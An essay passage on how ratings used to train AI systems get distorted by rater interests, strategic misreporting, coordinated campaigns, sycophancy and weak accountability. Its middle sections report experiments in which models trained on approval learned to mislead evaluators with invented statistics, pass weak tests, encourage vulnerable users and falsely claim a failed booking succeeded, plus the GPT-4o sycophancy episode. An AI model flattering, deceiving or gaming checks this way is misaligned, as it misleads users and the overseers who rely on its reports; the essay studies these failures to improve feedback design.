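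A jury can watch the other side question a witness who has a stake in the outcome, but a reward model is trained only on the rater's label. A developer therefore has more reason than a court to leave out a drug sales representative's judgments, provided it can find a pharmacist who knows as much and has nothing to gain.

Sometimes a developer can't avoid using raters who have a stake in the outcome. If the question is whether a chatbot accurately describes AI's effect on programming jobs, nearly every programmer has a stake. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains how American courts handle such cases. A judge with an interest may hear a case if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and nobody could hear it otherwise. A developer in this position could keep the programmers and add people whose interests point the other way, such as managers who hope to save on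 salaries. If the two groups agree, a shared stake can't easily explain their agreement.

### When a rating can hurt someone

In all these examples the rater wants something for herself. On marketplaces where people rate one another, raters also change their answers to spare the other person or avoid trouble. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studies a large online freelance market, which *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies as Upwork, where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 and the share of perfect ratings from 33% to 85%.

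The work might have improved, so the researchers looked for a second measure of the same employers' opinions. In 2013 the platform had begun asking employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and told them that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who privately chose "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, while hardly anyone gave a low public rating and a favorable private answer.

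The private question differed slightly from the public one, so an employer who admired a freelancer's work might still score her low privately because she was too expensive to hire again. But changes over time also suggest that public ratings became inflated. In the months after the platform switched to a private score from 0 to 10, private scores gradually fell while public ratings of the same jobs gradually rose. Employers' written comments also improved much less than their star ratings. According to a 2020 version of the paper, employers who called work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues use the comments as a benchmark to estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the rise in ratings over six years.

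Their explanation is that a low rating became more harmful as it became rarer. Three stars does little damage when many freelancers have three, but it can keep a freelancer from getting her next job when almost everyone else has five. A kind employer then gives four stars instead, and once enough employers do this, four stars looks bad too.

Fear also had some effect on the ratings. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so a freelancer couldn't answer a bad rating with one of her own, but she could still complain or refuse to help later.

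A change in policy helps to distinguish employers' kindness to freelancers from their fear of retaliation. After collecting the private scores for ten months, the platform began to show future employers each freelancer's average. It added new scores in batches, so freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers who had only feared retaliation therefore had little reason to change their scores. Yet private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Employers seem to have been protecting freelancers' prospects, even though their own names were hidden.

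In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) tested the effect of retaliation more directly, with an experiment on Airbnb in May and June 2014. Until then, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so a guest could read the host's review before writing their own. In the experiment, some hosts and guests kept the old system. For the others, Airbnb hid each review until both people had submitted one or the review period ended.

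Holtz and Fradkin report that hiding the reviews made guests 12% more likely, and hosts 17% more likely, to write something negative. Guests also gave hosts one star 31% less often, because they could no longer punish a host for a lukewarm review. These percentages look large partly because such reviews were already uncommon. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, and the share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%. Mantica adds in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the researchers found no effect on demand for hosts. Airbnb still adopted the new system for everyone that July.

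If guests had given high ratings mainly because they feared a bad review in return, hiding the reviews should have lowered ratings much more. The result fits what happened on the freelance market, where people kept protecting each other even when nobody could retaliate with a rating. But many guests may really have had an excellent stay.

This kind of inflation should be weaker for chatbots, since users usually don't worry that a thumbs-down will harm the chatbot. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings of products on Amazon are more spread out for a similar reason. The risk is greater when the ratings are of people whose work becomes training data. For instance, annotators may check one another's labels, or customers may rate a human support agent whose conversations later train a chatbot. The developer will probably get franker ratings if the ratings can't affect that person's pay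 or record. A company that also uses the ratings to decide who keeps their job should expect them to be less reliable for training.

### Exaggerating to get your way

A rater who cares about the result can also misreport to change it. Suppose a developer asks three people how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the mean of their answers. They want 4, 5 and 9, so honest answers would give a mean of 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 4, the mean falls to 4.67, much closer to what she wants.

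If the developer had used the median, or middle answer, the result would have been 5 whether she reported 4 or 0, because both are below the middle answer. Reporting anything above 5 would only have moved the result further from 4. The economist Hervé Moulin studied such rules in 1980. They work when each person has one favorite point and likes a result less the further it is from that point.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far the third rater is from the other two. If people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their favorite point, honest raters would be better off as a group with the mean. For favorite points of 4, 5 and 9, total dissatisfaction is 14 at the mean of 6 (4 + 1 + 9) and 17 at the median of 5 (1 + 0 + 16).

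Most AI raters only pick the better of two answers, so they can't report a zero, but they can still exaggerate. Suppose five people compare answers A, B and C in every pair. Three prefer B to A, two prefer A to B, and all five think C is the worst. If everyone is honest, B wins eight comparisons and A wins seven, so a reward model will score B highest. But if A's two supporters falsely rank C above B, B's total drops to six and A comes first.

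Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether training could remove raters' incentive to lie. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

One of their examples has two raters and two answers. The first rater might care only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each quality, while B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each of them and B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so A wins by 1 to 0.75. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail. A then appears to be worth nothing to him, so its total falls to 0.5 and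 B wins. He gains 0.25 by lying, and the second rater loses 0.5.

With more raters, a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group in the worst case. Unfortunately, a perfect defense can be nearly as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most

$$\frac{1}{k}$$

of the best possible average satisfaction, where $k$ is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is a tenth.

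The proof builds on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite about strategyproof voting rules, under which no voter can ever gain by lying. Such a rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter gives a very bad result when the other nine want the opposite, and so does choosing between two options that everybody dislikes. These are worst cases, so a strategyproof method may do better on ordinary ratings.

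The researchers get a better result by assuming that training can adjust each quality of the chatbot's answers separately. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and then chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Raters can still gain by lying, but the limit on that gain is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of qualities and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater. Four times as many comparisons per rater would cut the limit roughly in half. With enough raters and comparisons, the result also approaches the best one for the group.

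The assumption is hard to meet, because a chatbot usually can't give more detail without giving longer answers. Each rater must also judge a wide range of answers. The developer must know which ratings came from the same person, which is possible with a panel of named members but not with an anonymous thumbs-up button.

An ordinary paid annotator has little reason to rate strategically, because she doesn't know what the others chose and her labels are usually a tiny part of the total. Strategic rating is more likely when a few people supply most of the data, as about 20 workers did at one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, or when many people act together.

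### Groups that flood a channel

Businesses already manipulate ratings that anyone can submit. The 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation* cites Luca and Zervas's finding that restaurants used fake Yelp reviews to improve their own reputations and to harm competitors. Manipulation is harder in the freelance market the paper studies, because only an employer who has completed a contract can rate the freelancer, and larger contracts count for more.

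People with a stake in the outcome can also skew an open AI feedback channel. If a public leaderboard ranks models by visitors' votes, a developer's staff can vote for their own model and against competitors' models. Hiding the models' names until after the vote helps, though people who work on a model every day may recognize its style. Taking the median offers little protection against someone who opens enough accounts to cast more than half of the votes.

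Ratings are easiest to distort on subjects that get few of them. Suppose a chatbot's answers about a proposed dam get 200 ratings a month, and 120 of them are thumbs-up. If 100 campaigners then each press thumbs-down once from a real account, the approval rate drops from 60% to 40%.

The campaigners may be residents whose homes the dam would flood, and they do nothing wrong by organizing. If the developer wants to know what affected people think, it should hear from them. But in the open feedback channel they appear to be a third of the chatbot's users, when they might be 100 out of 20,000. A random sample of 400 users would include about two of them. The developer could invite such a sample to rate these answers instead of counting whoever turns up, and use the open channel to find possible mistakes for someone else to check.

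Two people in a sample of 400 can't tell much about what it is like to lose a home, so the developer should also survey the residents separately. Some philosophers would go further and give the residents more votes. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Torbjörn Tännsjö discusses the view that people's influence should be proportional to their stakes, and thinks it fits well with the idea of democracy as a way to add up interests. But people who get more votes for having a larger stake have a reason to exaggerate it, so an address in the valley is much better evidence of a stake than a strongly worded complaint.

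Open channels can mislead even without a campaign, because people who volunteer a rating differ from people who don't. In a second Airbnb experiment that Holtz and Fradkin describe, the company offered a $25 coupon for a review to half of a group of guests who had not reviewed their stay after many days. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The guests who had stayed silent were, on average, less happy than those who had written reviews without payment.

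### Disclose, recuse or count once

Raters in any role should disclose whom they work for and what they would gain from the outcome, because the developer can't tell this from their labels. The developer's next step depends on what it wants from the raters.

When raters report on a fact, those with a stake in the outcome should recuse themselves if someone equally knowledgeable can replace them. If nobody can, the developer should keep their ratings and check whether each one favors the rater's interests. A sales representative who says his company's drug is more dangerous than the chatbot claims is more credible than one who says it is safer, because the first has nothing to gain from his answer.

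When raters apply the designers' policy, it doesn't matter that they want the company to do well, because the designers want that too. Raters still should not compare the company's model with a rival's or grade answers they wrote themselves.

Patients who report their own needs don't have to recuse themselves. They disclose their stake only so that the developer knows whose needs are being reported. When a panel decides for the public, each member's judgment counts equally, no matter how much she has at stake or how many ratings she submits.

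Developers have a stake in how they apply these rules, but they can't recuse themselves from running their own training. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the maxim against judging one's own case is only a half-truth, because public law often lets institutions judge the limits of their own power, and sometimes should. But a company that runs a leaderboard and deletes a competitor's votes should delete its own employees' votes too.

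## Checking whether the AI system shaped the judgment

The AI system being rated can help produce a rating even when the rater has no prejudice, no boss watching and nothing to gain. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding. The chatbot tells her that she was looking after herself, she feels better, and she presses thumbs-up. The rating is her honest opinion, but the chatbot's answer removed the doubts she had when she asked.

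A system trained for approval can get it by improving its answers or by influencing the person who judges them. It might flatter her, hide a mistake, or persuade her of a view that makes its answers look good. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training counts a thumbs-up from a flattered user as much as one from a user who got good advice. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with people sycophancy.

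The wording of a question can also shape a preference, but a developer can reword the question. An answer's influence is harder to remove when people are judging that answer.

### Which self should give the score

One might hope to solve the problem by asking the user at a better time, either before the system has influenced her or long afterward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why neither choice is safe. They use $\theta$ for everything about a person's state of mind that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. The total score for what a system does over $H$ steps is then

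$$R_\theta(x_1) + R_\theta(x_2) + \dots + R_\theta(x_H)$$

where $x_t$ stands for the system's action at step $t$ together with the situations before and after it, and $R_\theta(x_t)$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ would give it. Ordinary training assumes a single fixed $R$. If the system's actions can change $\theta$, somebody has to decide which $\theta$ to use.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and scores each showing at −100. But one showing turns him into a believer, and a believer scores each showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the totals over three days are:

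| Who gives the score | Show him conspiracies every day | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Asking Bob at the end rewards the system for changing his mind and ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF comes close to this, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

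Asking Bob each day seems fairer, and it would protect him if the system planned only one day ahead. If it plans further ahead, the approval he gives as a believer outweighs his first-day objection by the third day. Short-term planning doesn't always prevent harm, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and disappoints the user later.

Asking Bob as he was at the start gives the answer most people would want, but only because he started out skeptical. If he had started as a believer, the system would follow the same rule by continuing to show him conspiracy theories and pulling him back whenever he lost interest. What a person wanted earlier can also be a poor guide to what is good for him later. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make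 him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. One rule scores everything by the preferences Bob would have developed without the system, so it forgoes any help the system could give him in developing better ones. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every self Bob could become would be at least as happy with the result as with being left alone. In Bob's case, the system could do nothing. This rule would not work for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people.

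A developer has to ask how the change came about, because the numbers alone don't show whether to trust the earlier or the later self. The same table could describe a child who hates piano practice at first and loves it later, and most people would side with that child's later self.

### Misled evaluators and targeted users

Two experiments later in 2024 tested what happens when developers train models on approval. Both used small models that are now far behind the best, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but their designs still show how the loop works.

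Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which outputs came from a model trained with RLHF.

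| Task | What the reward was based on | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs of the models after RLHF, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise. Those outputs included more convincing made-up statistics, more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. In one example, the program from the model after RLHF passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with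 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at their tasks and misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The programming reward didn't include any human judgments, though. It used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for a hurried person, so the programming result shows what a lax check can teach. The short time limits also made the evaluators easier to fool, but some commercial raters have reported deadlines just as short.

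Wen and colleagues' model had no information about its evaluators, whereas a chatbot's users reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from their background details and encouraged them, while advising everyone else normally. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

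In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

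The researchers simulated the users with another AI model and chose the users' weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. It also gives a reason to prefer outside annotators, because a model usually has no information about them and can't adapt its tactics to each one. Williams and colleagues note that this protection disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

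### Do real people reward flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot.

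In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. The replies also changed people's minds about the dispute. After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot scored themselves 25% higher on being in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the study in *Science* in March 2026. It varied whether the 801 participants thought a reply came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its flattery shifted their view of the dispute just as much as a supposed person's did. Telling raters that an AI wrote the answer is therefore unlikely to protect their judgment. Across the three experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15%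 higher in quality.

The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore come as much from people disliking criticism as from their liking flattery. Either way, training on the ratings pushes the chatbot toward agreement.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without reading them. They looked for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or make personal decisions for them. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-ups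 than average.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had explicitly trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it too sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. So training a reward model for honesty doesn't reliably undo the behavior that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encourage.

These are correlations, and people who seek reassurance may simply give more thumbs-up ratings. A randomized experiment like Cheng and colleagues' avoids that problem but can't show how often such conversations happen, so each kind of evidence makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

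### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic. Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Users in a trial seemed to like the new model, but the model was flattering them. OpenAI gave their opinions more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

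The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, on April 29, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Three days later, the company announced changes to how it approves a launch:

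- Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review.
- The opinions of hands-on testers count for more.
- Some models go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.

OpenAI also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is a fair reason to train on thumbs-down ratings, but a weaker one for rewarding responses that get a thumbs-up.

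Most of these changes help OpenAI catch a sycophantic model before release. The promise about long-term satisfaction goes further, because it concerns the reward itself. It should help when users later regret an answer. But it also relies on users' later judgments, and a user who has spent a year with an agreeable chatbot may now expect agreement. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained over a longer period also has more ways to influence people, because some kinds of influence take time.

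### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI system's influence can improve a person's judgment, so a developer shouldn't discard every judgment that a system has influenced. For example, a user who believes that antibiotics cure colds may change her mind when a chatbot explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't affect viruses. She then gives the answer a thumbs-up, which she wouldn't have done if she still held her earlier belief.

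The chatbot gave her a reason she could check, and if it turned out to be false, she could change her mind back. Manipulation works whether or not there is a good reason. If the chatbot had instead told her that someone as perceptive as she is would surely see through her doctor's advice, the compliment would have worked equally well for or against taking antibiotics.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to turn this kind of distinction into limits developers could measure. They agree with Carroll and colleagues that preferences change, but object that following the most cautious of the eight rules would often mean doing nothing. They see influence as natural and unavoidable, so they think developers should govern it. Three of their limits are directly relevant to ratings.

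The first, epistemic integrity, says that a system shouldn't make a person's factual beliefs less accurate when her preferences depend on them. If $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ is the error in a belief $b$ at time $t$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

or, in words, that the error should not be expected to grow. This covers factual mistakes only, not moral disagreements. The second, reflective endorsement, says that when the person looks back, she shouldn't think that some readily available alternative would have been better. The third, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast her preferences move compared with where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

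Bob's case shows why a developer needs more than one of these limits. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him, because it relies on how he judges the change afterward, and by then he is happy with his new beliefs. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the conspiracy theories are false and somebody can establish that. Bounded influence would prevent his sudden conversion, but it might also prevent a sound argument from changing his mind in an afternoon.

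Flattery is harder to catch because a sentence like "You did what was right for you" contains no factual claim that anyone can easily refute. Kanwal and Tran offer a further limit, inner coherence, which means that a system shouldn't serve a person's passing wants in ways that conflict with her lasting commitments. The woman who missed the wedding may want comfort tonight and also care about her sister. A reply that comforts her in a way that makes a reconciliation less likely would count against the system.

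Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments and don't specify the thresholds. They also concede that the absence of intervention is a bad baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their limits are most useful as a list of things to measure.

### Asking again later

The simplest test is to ask the same people again after they have had time to act on the advice. Suppose a developer takes 2,000 users with a family quarrel and randomly assigns 1,000 to a flattering version of a chatbot and 1,000 to a candid one. Right after the conversation, 80% of the flattering version's users approve of it, compared with 72% for the candid version. A month later, 500 users from each group answer a follow-up, and approval is 58% for the flattering version and 70% for the candid one. Training would favor the candid version only if it used the later ratings.

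The 500 people who replied may differ from the 500 who didn't, so the developer should compare the two groups' original ratings of the chatbot. If those ratings were similar, the drop is less likely to be due to who chose to reply.

There is some evidence that users may later regret acting on AI advice. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it. One said, "it wasn't me". The Decoder reports that approval was below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted on such advice. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers could usually detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who has just complained is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

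Approval did not drop among users who had adopted false beliefs. Most still held those beliefs, even after acting on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Waiting longer wouldn't help a developer detect this, since nothing has happened to change the user's mind.

### Rating again after a fact-check

To check whether a rating depended on a false belief, the developer can give the rater the missing facts and ask her to rate the answer again. The user with the failed booking would see the error message, and the student judging a program would see the results of the full test suite. If one model's ratings fall much more than another's, its first ratings partly measured how well its answers hid its mistakes.

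The facts used to check an answer have to come from outside the AI system, since a model that produces false statistics can also produce a false confirmation of them. Checking every answer would cost too much, but a random sample is enough to compare two models. The sample should include answers that users rated highly, because a developer that investigates only complaints will miss the deceptions users didn't notice.

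A fact-check is of little help in the wedding case, because the user may have told the chatbot nothing false and the chatbot's reply may have contained no factual claims.

### Asking someone who wasn't in the conversation

An outsider can help when a chatbot flatters its user, because the flattery isn't aimed at her. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were outsiders too, and the models still misled them, so the outsider should form her own view before she sees the system's reply. In the wedding example, she would read the user's account, decide whether the user was in the wrong, and only then rate the chatbot's answer.

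Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models judged the same posts and sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. A model that sides with the user half the time when a crowd of strangers wouldn't is probably responding to who is asking, although Reddit users aren't a moral authority and, like the models, heard only one side.

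The outsider may miss things only the user knows. If the user had just lost a child and needed comfort more than a verdict, a gentle reply may have been right. It makes sense to ask the user whether she felt understood, ask the outsider whether the advice was fair, and keep the two ratings separate.

Outsiders can also miss harm aimed at a few people. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the bad ones (0.98⁵⁰). With 200 conversations, the chance falls to about 2%. The developer can improve the odds by including extra conversations with users who seem isolated or unusually dependent on the chatbot.

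A member of a public panel who talks to a chatbot every day may have picked up from it her idea of how a chatbot should behave, so checking that she took no part in a particular conversation isn't enough. She still has a right to vote on the question, as does anyone whose views come from newspapers or friends. The developer should also recruit people who have never used such a system and report how the two groups' answers differ. The public panel that wrote principles for Anthropic admitted only people already familiar with generative AI, so it probably excluded many of the people needed for this comparison.

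## Checking who answers for the judgment

Most of the checks described so far depend on finding the rater again. A developer can't repeat a question, correct a false belief or ask about a conflict of interest if it doesn't know whose judgment it has. When nobody has to answer for a judgment, a mistake can do harm for a long time before anyone notices.

KQED's *Black and Brown Gig Workers Report Lower Ratings* describes Ashley Salas, who delivered for Instacart in San Francisco. After some customers gave her less than perfect ratings, she went from making $200 a day to struggling to make $100. She never learned whether they marked her down because she had done something wrong, because they were in a bad mood, or because she is part Pacific Islander and part Native American.

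A judgment is fully accountable if someone can trace it to a person, ask that person for reasons, correct it if it is wrong, and hold someone responsible for its effects. Few sources meet all four conditions:

| | Anonymous star rating | Paid rater's label | Expert panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trace it? | Usually the platform, but not the worker | The contractor; the developer may see only a code | Anyone who knows the members' names |
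| Can anyone ask for reasons? | Rarely | Yes, if someone follows up | Yes, and the panel can publish them |
| Can anyone correct it? | Only if the platform lets the worker dispute it | A reviewer can, though the rater may never hear about it | The panel can reconsider |
| Who is responsible for its effects? | Mostly the platform that acts on it | The contractor and the developer | The panel for its advice, the developer for following it |

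Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if her role required her to guard against it, her action helps explain it, and she was able to know what she was doing. A passenger who gives a driver four stars as praise may not know that four stars count against the driver. The company that runs the platform does know, because it set the cutoff, so it bears most of the responsibility.

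### The secret ballot

Yet people trust elections in which nobody can trace a vote, ask the voter for reasons or correct her mistake. Secrecy protects her from an employer or landlord who might punish her for how she voted. Raters need similar protection. A contract worker who fears losing his shifts could rate honestly if his supervisor couldn't see his labels.

Brennan and Pettit argue in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990) that secrecy also makes people vote worse. In their example, a voter would be $12,000 better off under one candidate and has a 1 in 12,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, so voting for his own interest is worth one dollar to him. With so little at stake, he can easily vote on whim or prejudice, and he never has to defend his choice. If his friends and colleagues might find out how he voted, wanting their respect would push him toward a vote he could justify to them.

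A rater is in much the same position. One label among 100,000 barely changes the reward, so if nobody will ever ask her about it, she has little reason to do more than pick the longer answer.

Brennan and Pettit don't think open voting would bring back bribery and threats. They think a large electorate has too many voters to bribe, and they expect the law, public opinion and rival powers such as unions to restrain employers. Where intimidation persists, as they thought it did in Northern Ireland, they accept secrecy as second best. By that standard, paid raters should usually be able to hide their labels from their bosses, because a workforce of 40 is small enough to threaten one person at a time, the contractor controls everyone's pay, and few raters have a union strong enough to protect them.

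In *Open Voting in General Elections*, the political theorist Bernard Manin doubts that open voting would improve votes, even if nobody threatened voters. He points out that nobody would read millions of voting records. People would look up their relatives, neighbors and colleagues, who are no less selfish or malicious than the voter. Candidates would also check how individuals voted and could reward or punish them for it, and the wealthy would gain the most influence.

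Manin's point about candidates is weaker against Brennan and Pettit's actual proposal, which keeps no record of votes. Supporters of A might walk to one booth and supporters of B to another, in front of whoever else is there. But rating systems usually keep a record of every label, so his objection applies fully to them.

Manin limits his argument to general elections and leaves out committees and juries. A developer can accept it and still name the members of an expert panel, whose qualifications and reasons matter more than their number. Experts may defer to one another, as some of Google's raters did in consensus meetings. In *Open-Secret Voting*, Vermeule (2015) suggests combining an open and a secret vote in one procedure, so that the group in effect gives a second opinion. If 12 doctors reject a chatbot's answer by 7 to 5 in a secret vote and then approve it by 10 to 2 in an open one,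 either having to give reasons changed some minds or some doctors didn't want to contradict a senior colleague. The developer should find out which before using the verdict.

### Who should be able to trace a rating

A rating can be traceable without being visible to everyone. John Stuart Mill, whom Brennan and Pettit quote, came to support open voting around 1860 because he thought voters' selfishness had become a bigger danger than threats from landlords and employers. Developers can likewise compare the danger of a rater's bias with the danger of others putting pressure on the rater. A paid rater has more to fear from her employer than a passenger has from the driver he rates, but a prejudiced passenger can get the driver fired.

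For paid raters, the best arrangement is probably to let an outside auditor trace labels to individual raters, while hiding the labels from the contractor that employs them. The auditor gives each rater a random code and keeps the only list that matches codes to names. The contractor learns how many tasks each rater completed, so that it can pay them, but not which answers they chose. The developer sees the labels with their codes, so it can repeat questions, stop using a rater who fails a test of relevant knowledge, and send a rater questions through the auditor. If a rater reports a threat, the auditor can examine the labels from that shift.

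This arrangement can fail in several ways. If all five members of a team mark down the company's model, the team's total reveals how each of them voted, so the auditor should release totals only for large groups. Software that lets the contractor watch raters' screens, like the monitoring program that Mercor required, could make the arrangement useless. An auditor whom the developer can dismiss at any time has a reason to please the developer.

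How much people should disclose, and to whom, depends on what they are judging. An expert who vouches for a drug dose should give the developer her name and qualifications. Raters applying a style guide can usually show their labels to a supervisor, but not when they are comparing the company's model with a rival's. Members of a panel that decides on the public's behalf owe the company no explanation. They should vote in secret, and the auditor should confirm that each is a real person who voted only once.

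Customers are a harder case because a courier who gets a bad rating needs enough detail to answer it, but she also knows where the customer lives. The platform could withhold the customer's name and show her the complaint several days later, together with other customers' ratings. If the complaint is about spilled soup and she delivered only one soup order that week, she will still know who wrote it. The platform itself may then have to investigate the complaint.

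### Labels that no person made

Tracing a label to someone's account doesn't prove that that person made the judgment. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues had crowdworkers summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them used a language model. Summarizing takes longer than choosing between two answers, so these workers may have been more tempted to use a model than workers who compare answers. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that answered in keeping with an invented biography and passed 99.8% of attention checks. Passing these checks, which were designed to catch careless people, therefore no longer shows that a person answered.

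Some tests for good raters could even favor machines. A language model that gives the same answer each time will do well when a developer repeats questions, and it can write plausible reasons on request. If 50 raters secretly consult the same chatbot, the developer may think it has 50 independent opinions when it has something closer to one. If the developer is also training that chatbot, the training will reinforce the chatbot's existing habits as if people had approved them.

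A short conversation with a rater about a few randomly chosen labels is harder to fake than a written comment. Recording every keystroke might catch more cheating, but it would also let an employer see how each person voted. Developers should pay for enough time to do the work and let raters say when they used a tool. If a developer chooses to have a language model grade responses, whoever picked the model and wrote its instructions is responsible for the labels, but nobody has taken on that responsibility when a rater secretly uses one.

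### Agency laundering

A company can also use real human judgments to avoid answering for its own choices. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but doesn't want to face the anger of the people who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows oppose the subject, and when people complain, she replies that the committee decided.

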